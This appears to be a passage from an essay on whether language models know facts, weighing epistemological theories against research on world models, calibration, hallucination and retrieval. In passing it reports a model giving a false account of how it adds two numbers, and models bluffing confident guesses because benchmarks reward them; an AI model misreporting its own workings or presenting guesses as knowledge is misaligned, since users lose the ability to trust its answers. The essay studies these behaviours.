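Text contains a surprising amount of information about what the senses perceive. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, which compared how colours are arranged in the language model BERT's activations with how they are arranged in a standard three-dimensional colour space. The two arrangements were related, although BERT was trained only on text. This is possible because the way people write about colours reflects how the colours look. For example, people describe some oranges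 as reddish but hardly ever describe one as bluish.

Qihui Xu and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2025, using human ratings of about 4,400 words. People rated qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, how much they experience the thing through each sense, and how much they act on it with different parts of the body. The language models agreed with people best on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less well on sensory features, and least on features related to action. Models that had also trained on images agreed better with people on visual features, as one would expect. The two groups of models differed in other ways too, so images may not account for the whole improvement.

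In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson asked what experience could teach someone who already had all the text. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision there. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson concluded that there was a fact about seeing red that her books could not teach her. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that she learns no new fact but gains abilities, such as recognising red when she sees it and imagining it when she doesn't. Another reply is that she becomes acquainted with a colour she previously knew only by description.

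If Jackson is right, a text-trained model lacks certain facts, and more text will not supply them. A camera might not supply them either, because that depends on whether the model has any experiences. If Nemirow and Lewis are right that Mary gains abilities, we can test for part of what the model lacks. A model trained on images can pick out the red tomato in a photograph, so it has at least one of those abilities. If Mary gains acquaintance instead, a camera might give a model something like acquaintance with the Eiffel Tower, though seeing the tower in old photographs is very different from seeing the tower itself.

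On any of these readings, Mary knew before she left the room that ripe tomatoes are red. Her case gives no reason to deny that a model without a camera can know that too. Mary did, however, have more experience to draw on than the model does, because she had a body and had seen shapes and shades of grey.

### How much of a world?

Paul's statement seems too strong if a world model can be small or partial. The best Othello network has a state for each square, uses those states to choose moves, and responds correctly to boards that could not have appeared in its training. That seems enough to count as a model of the board, even if the network uses it poorly in new tasks. Her statement is about language models, though, and the evidence there is thinner. If she means a single coherent model that a system relies on for every task, the seating puzzles and the simulated worlds support her. But people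 may not have such a model either. A Parisian, for example, can know the metro map and the streets above it without knowing how they fit together.

Freeborn proposes that neural networks often have "fractured understanding". They capture real regularities in pieces that are reliable locally but seldom combine into a few general principles. He does not extend this to language models, which he thinks need separate treatment. The description would fit a model that plans good walking routes around the Louvre but bad ones two districts away.

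Researchers could test for a partial world model by writing texts about the streets of Varn, the invented town with the museum. Residents' diaries, directions to shops and complaints about roadworks would all fit one map, which the researchers would never show to the model. They would also write texts in the same style about a second town, whose streets fit no possible map. A model that only learned which words go together should do about equally well on both towns.

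After reading two different routes to Varn's fish market, the model should give the same directions onward from there. If the researchers changed the activations that represent the bridge as open, every route across the bridge should change, and no others. They could also use a few examples to teach the model a new task, such as estimating how long a walk takes, and see whether it learned faster for Varn than for the impossible town. A model might pass all these tests for the streets around the market and fail them on the far side of the river. It would then have a world model of part of Varn, and the researchers could identify which part.

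## Are a model's true answers reliable enough to count as knowledge?

A model that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris may have guessed. Nearly all epistemologists deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, though they disagree about what rules out luck. Two of their proposals are easy to turn into tests on a model. One requires that the answer come from a process that usually gives true answers, and the other requires that this particular answer could not easily have been wrong.

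*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses Ernest Sosa's distinction between accurate performances, which succeed, and apt ones, which succeed through competence. The paper argues that models which act correctly but explain their actions incorrectly are accurate but not apt. But an incorrect explanation doesn't show that the model lacked competence. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a false account of how it adds 36 and 59, yet it produces the answer through a competent mechanism. A better sign of whether a correct answer was lucky is how often the same process produces wrong ones.

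### Reliability and safety

Alvin Goldman introduced the requirement of a reliable process in 1979, when he proposed process reliabilism. Memory and good reasoning meet this requirement, but hunches and wishful thinking do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the required share of true beliefs is vague, but it must be well above 0.5 and can be less than 1. Researchers would apply this to a model by collecting many questions that the same process answers and calculating the share of true answers.

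The safety condition, which Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended, requires that if someone were to believe p, p would be true. Read literally, this is too easy to meet. The Eiffel Tower would be in Paris however someone came to believe it was, so even a person who chose the city by sticking a pin in a map would meet the condition. The condition therefore has to cover the other answers that the same method could easily have given. Testing a model for this means keeping the question fixed, varying things that could easily have been different, such as the wording and the random choice of tokens, and looking for false answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reliability across many uses of a method "global" and reliability in situations linked to the actual one "local".

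Suppose researchers ask a model where the Eiffel Tower is in 100 different wordings, and it outputs "Paris" 97 times. They do the same for a minor fountain in Turin, and it outputs "Turin" 55 times. If the wordings are a random sample of those that users write, the true rates of correct answers are probably between 92 and 99 per cent for the tower and between 45 and 64 per cent for the fountain. The model's answers about the tower comfortably pass Goldman's test, but its answers about the fountain don't. The model has still learned something about the fountain, because picking cities at random would hardly ever produce "Turin".

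Whether the answer about the tower is safe depends on which wordings failed. If the three failures were a riddle and two badly misspelt questions, ordinary users never come close to getting a wrong answer. If one of them was "Where's the Eiffel Tower?", many users come close to getting one, and the answer would not be safe on a strict reading. The answer about the fountain seems unsafe on any reading, since a user who read "Turin" could easily have phrased the question differently and read "Milan".

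### Which process?

These verdicts assume we know which process to count. Suppose that 40 of the 100 questions about the fountain mention that it is in Piedmont, the region around Turin. The model gets 38 of those right, but only 17 of the other 60. Suppose also that the tower is typical of famous landmarks and the fountain of obscure ones. If a user asks one of the questions that mention Piedmont and the model correctly answers "Turin", every row of the table describes that same event.

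| Description of the process | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answering users' questions about landmarks, nine in ten of which concern famous ones | 93% |
| Answering questions about landmarks, half famous and half obscure | 76% |
| Answering questions about this fountain | 55% |
| Answering questions about this fountain that mention Piedmont | 95% |
| Answering this exact question, always choosing the most probable token | 100% |

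This is the generality problem, and it isn't peculiar to machines. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes that he is looking at a computer. He is using visual perception, but also visual perception under favourable conditions, and visual perception under favourable conditions at that place and time. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, hold that a complete reliabilist theory must identify clearly which processes it means. Olsson reports that they consider the theory "radically incomplete" without a principled way to choose among such descriptions. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, counts reliabilism among the leading theories of justification, despite its well-known problems.

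Researchers can look for the mechanism behind a model's answer, which they can seldom do with a person. An intervention might show that the model relies only on the word "Piedmont" and answers "Turin" for any landmark in the region. The mechanism would then be wrong about every landmark in Piedmont outside Turin, and the 95 per cent would greatly overstate its reliability. Fierro and colleagues likewise suggest distinguishing mechanisms that recall facts from mechanisms that guess. But researchers can describe a mechanism broadly or narrowly too, so finding it leaves fewer descriptions to choose from, but still more than one.

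### Does the model's confidence match its accuracy?

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day this power leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks the belief is unjustified, even though its source is reliable. A model might be in Norman's position if it answers questions about landmarks well but nothing in it distinguishes those answers from its worst ones. A model whose confidence rises and falls with its accuracy would have a better claim to justification, and Fierro and colleagues mention a proposal to treat such a model's probabilities as a kind of justification.

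The match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If the model is 95 per cent confident in each of its 100 answers about the tower and 90 per cent confident in each of those about the fountain, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.35, and the calibration error is 0.185. If its confidence about the fountain were 55 per cent, the error would fall to 0.01. This better calibration would help a user tell which answers to rely on, but the answers about the fountain would be no more reliable, and the model would still not know where the fountain is.

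Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because it penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose that in a certain kind of sentence, a model gives one continuation a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, but the first is correct 55 per cent of the time. Its average penalty is 1.09. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the average would be 0.69, so training pushes the model towards those figures. However, "correct" here means agreeing with the text. Where the text is often wrong, a model can be well calibrated to it and badly calibrated to the facts.

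Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers, according to a summary in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Later training can make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

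Work from 2025 reports similar results in less detail. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. It attributes this to training on human preferences, since raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. *KnowRL* (2025) cites a finding that even leading models misjudge their competence in more than one case in five. That figure doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare degrees of confidence with accuracy. *KnowRL* uses reinforcement learning to make a model's judgements of its abilities more consistent, so later training need not make self-knowledge worse, though a model can be consistently wrong about its limits. GPT-4's results may not hold for the models of late 2026, which need their own measurements on both open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

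### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The researchers trace such invented answers, usually called hallucinations, to two causes, one in pretraining and one in how developers score models afterwards.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has never read. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors of a pretrained model, which is roughly

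error rate ≥ share of training examples whose fact appears only once − miscalibration − small corrections

If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their share indicates how many others the text left out. In the same way, a naturalist who has caught many species only once can infer that many others are still uncaught.

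The limit applies to a model that matches the text it learned from. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, but it would predict text very badly. *The System Hallucination Scale* mentions a 2024 proof that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Although some ignorance is therefore unavoidable, Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers could still avoid hallucinating by declining everything else.

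Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 8 of them right, so it scores 68 to the first one's 60. If all its guesses had been wrong, the two would have tied. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that scoring fabrication and honest refusal the same ignores a large difference in risk. It proposes measuring restraint directly, along with the calibration of the answers a model gives.

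Kalai and colleagues would instead change the marking of existing tests. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Answering about the fountain would lose 0.8 points on average, so the model should decline, while answering about the tower would gain 0.88. The model that guessed would now score −28, and the one that declined would keep its 60.

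This argument about incentives doesn't show how much of any particular model's guessing those incentives explain. It does give a reason not to take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge, because if training rewards bluffing, a guess will look the same as a recalled fact.

### Recognising a name

Lindsey and colleagues found part of what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball. When they asked it in that format which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

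The difference seems to come from a default of refusing to answer. Any question in the chat format activates units that lead to a refusal, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, the basketball player, activates units associated with known people and answers, which suppress the refusal. When the researchers switched on these "known" units in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, in one case chess. When they suppressed the units in the question about Jordan, the model's answers sometimes became uncertain.

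The same arrangement can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" units, and strongly suppressing those units eventually led the model to refuse. The model had apparently recognised his name and answered without having a paper to match it.

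The explanation is incomplete. Activating the units for unknown names did not make the model refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had an effect only when they were much stronger than the model's ordinary activity.

If the model had guessed a paper that Karpathy did write, its answer would have been true but still not knowledge, because it would have picked a well-known paper in the right field and been lucky. A model's familiarity with a name is a sensible guide to whether it has a fact, but this guide should fail most often for obscure facts about famous things. A test of what a model knows about the Eiffel Tower could therefore include the name of its first lift operator. If the model invented a name, that would show that its willingness to answer is poor evidence that it knows, but not that it was guessing when it said the tower is in Paris.

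### Learning from what people wrote

People learn most of what they know about distant places from others. A child in Lima knows where the Eiffel Tower is because a teacher told her or she read it in a book. A model's training text consists largely of things people have asserted, so perhaps the model learns from testimony as she does.

To learn from testimony, a hearer normally has to understand what the speaker says and take it as a claim about the world. A parrot that picks up "The tower is in Paris" from a tour guide has not learned where the tower is. Paul holds that models lack functional competence and do not seem to have world models, which gives a reason to doubt that they learn from testimony.

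One reply is that understanding can come later than the words. A child may recite that Paris is the capital of France with little idea of what a capital is, and she doesn't have to relearn the fact when she learns the concept. A reliabilist can add that what matters is how the answer depends on the fact. People saw where the Eiffel Tower was and wrote it down, others corrected mistakes, and training preserved the result. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls what a model can inherit this way "derivative answerability". If the tower had stood in Lyon, people would have written "Lyon", and the model would have answered the same. Its answer therefore also meets Robert Nozick's condition on knowledge, that the person would not have believed p if p had been false.

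The reply shows that a model's answers can depend on the facts through other people's words. But a thermometer's reading also depends on the temperature, and a thermometer doesn't learn from testimony. Whether a model has learned from testimony or merely registered it depends on how much the model understands, and the evidence on world models suggests that this varies a good deal from one subject to another.

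Pretraining is also less discriminating than a good listener, because it treats a joke and a city register alike. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat common misconceptions from their training text, although later training removes some. A model's answers also stop depending on the facts when training ends. If a museum later moves across town, a model with fixed weights will keep giving the old address. It may have known where the museum was and then stopped knowing, although nothing in the model changed.

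### Copying from a document

A search tool restores the connection, because the model can find the museum's website and copy the new address. The answer's reliability then depends on several steps. If the search finds the right page 95 per cent of the time, such pages are correct 98 per cent of the time, and the model copies correctly 99 per cent of the time, all three steps succeed about 92 per cent of the time. Goldman has a separate rule for processes that start from existing beliefs, such as inference. They justify a new belief only if the beliefs they start from are justified. Copying is similar, because even perfect copying from a bad source produces wrong answers.

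A retrieved document can also make a model's answers worse. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave language models questions along with various kinds of evidence. Their confidence and accuracy were high when the evidence was true and relevant. Their responses were inconsistent when the evidence conflicted. Irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy, though it should not change a rational person's confidence. A model that could have answered correctly on its own may therefore do worse because a search returned an irrelevant page.

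To find out what the model contributes, researchers could give it the museum's real page, a copy with a false address, and the false copy with a recent city notice that contradicts it. The model adds nothing to the answer's reliability if it repeats the page every time, but it makes the answer safer than the page alone if it detects the contradiction and checks a third source. Reynolds attributes this capacity for correction to the model, records and tools together, not to the model alone. It would then be more accurate to say that the agent knows the new address, and only while it has access to the page or a record of it.

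### What would license "knows"

To test a single fact, researchers should use wordings drawn from real users, including some that describe the tower without naming it, and repeat them with the usual random choice of tokens. If the model makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. With 59 error-free trials, they can be equally confident only that it is below 5 per cent. As the fountain shows, they should also ask about neighbouring facts with different answers, in case a shortcut is producing the right city. A model that passed would know that the tower is in Paris by any standard that requires only truth and reliability. Someone who also requires a world model or a single internal cause would need the further experiments on those.

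A claim that a model knows a topic needs to be tested on a random sample of the topic's facts, including obscure ones. The test should report both the share of questions the model answers and the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose that one model answers 120 of 200 questions about landmarks, declines the rest, and gets 114 right, while another answers all 200 and gets 130 right. The second gives more true answers, but 35 per cent of its answers are false, compared with 5 per cent for the first. The first has a better claim to know what it says, though it covers less of the topic.

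A single accuracy score cannot show that a model as a whole is a knower, because the score depends on the mix of questions. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time about famous things and 55 per cent about obscure ones could score anywhere between those figures. Researchers could instead test whether, when the model expresses more than 95 per cent confidence, it is right at least 95 per cent of the time in every topic they test, including topics that few documents discuss. If it is, a user could reasonably say that the model knows the answer whenever it is that confident, without first finding out how often people write about the subject.
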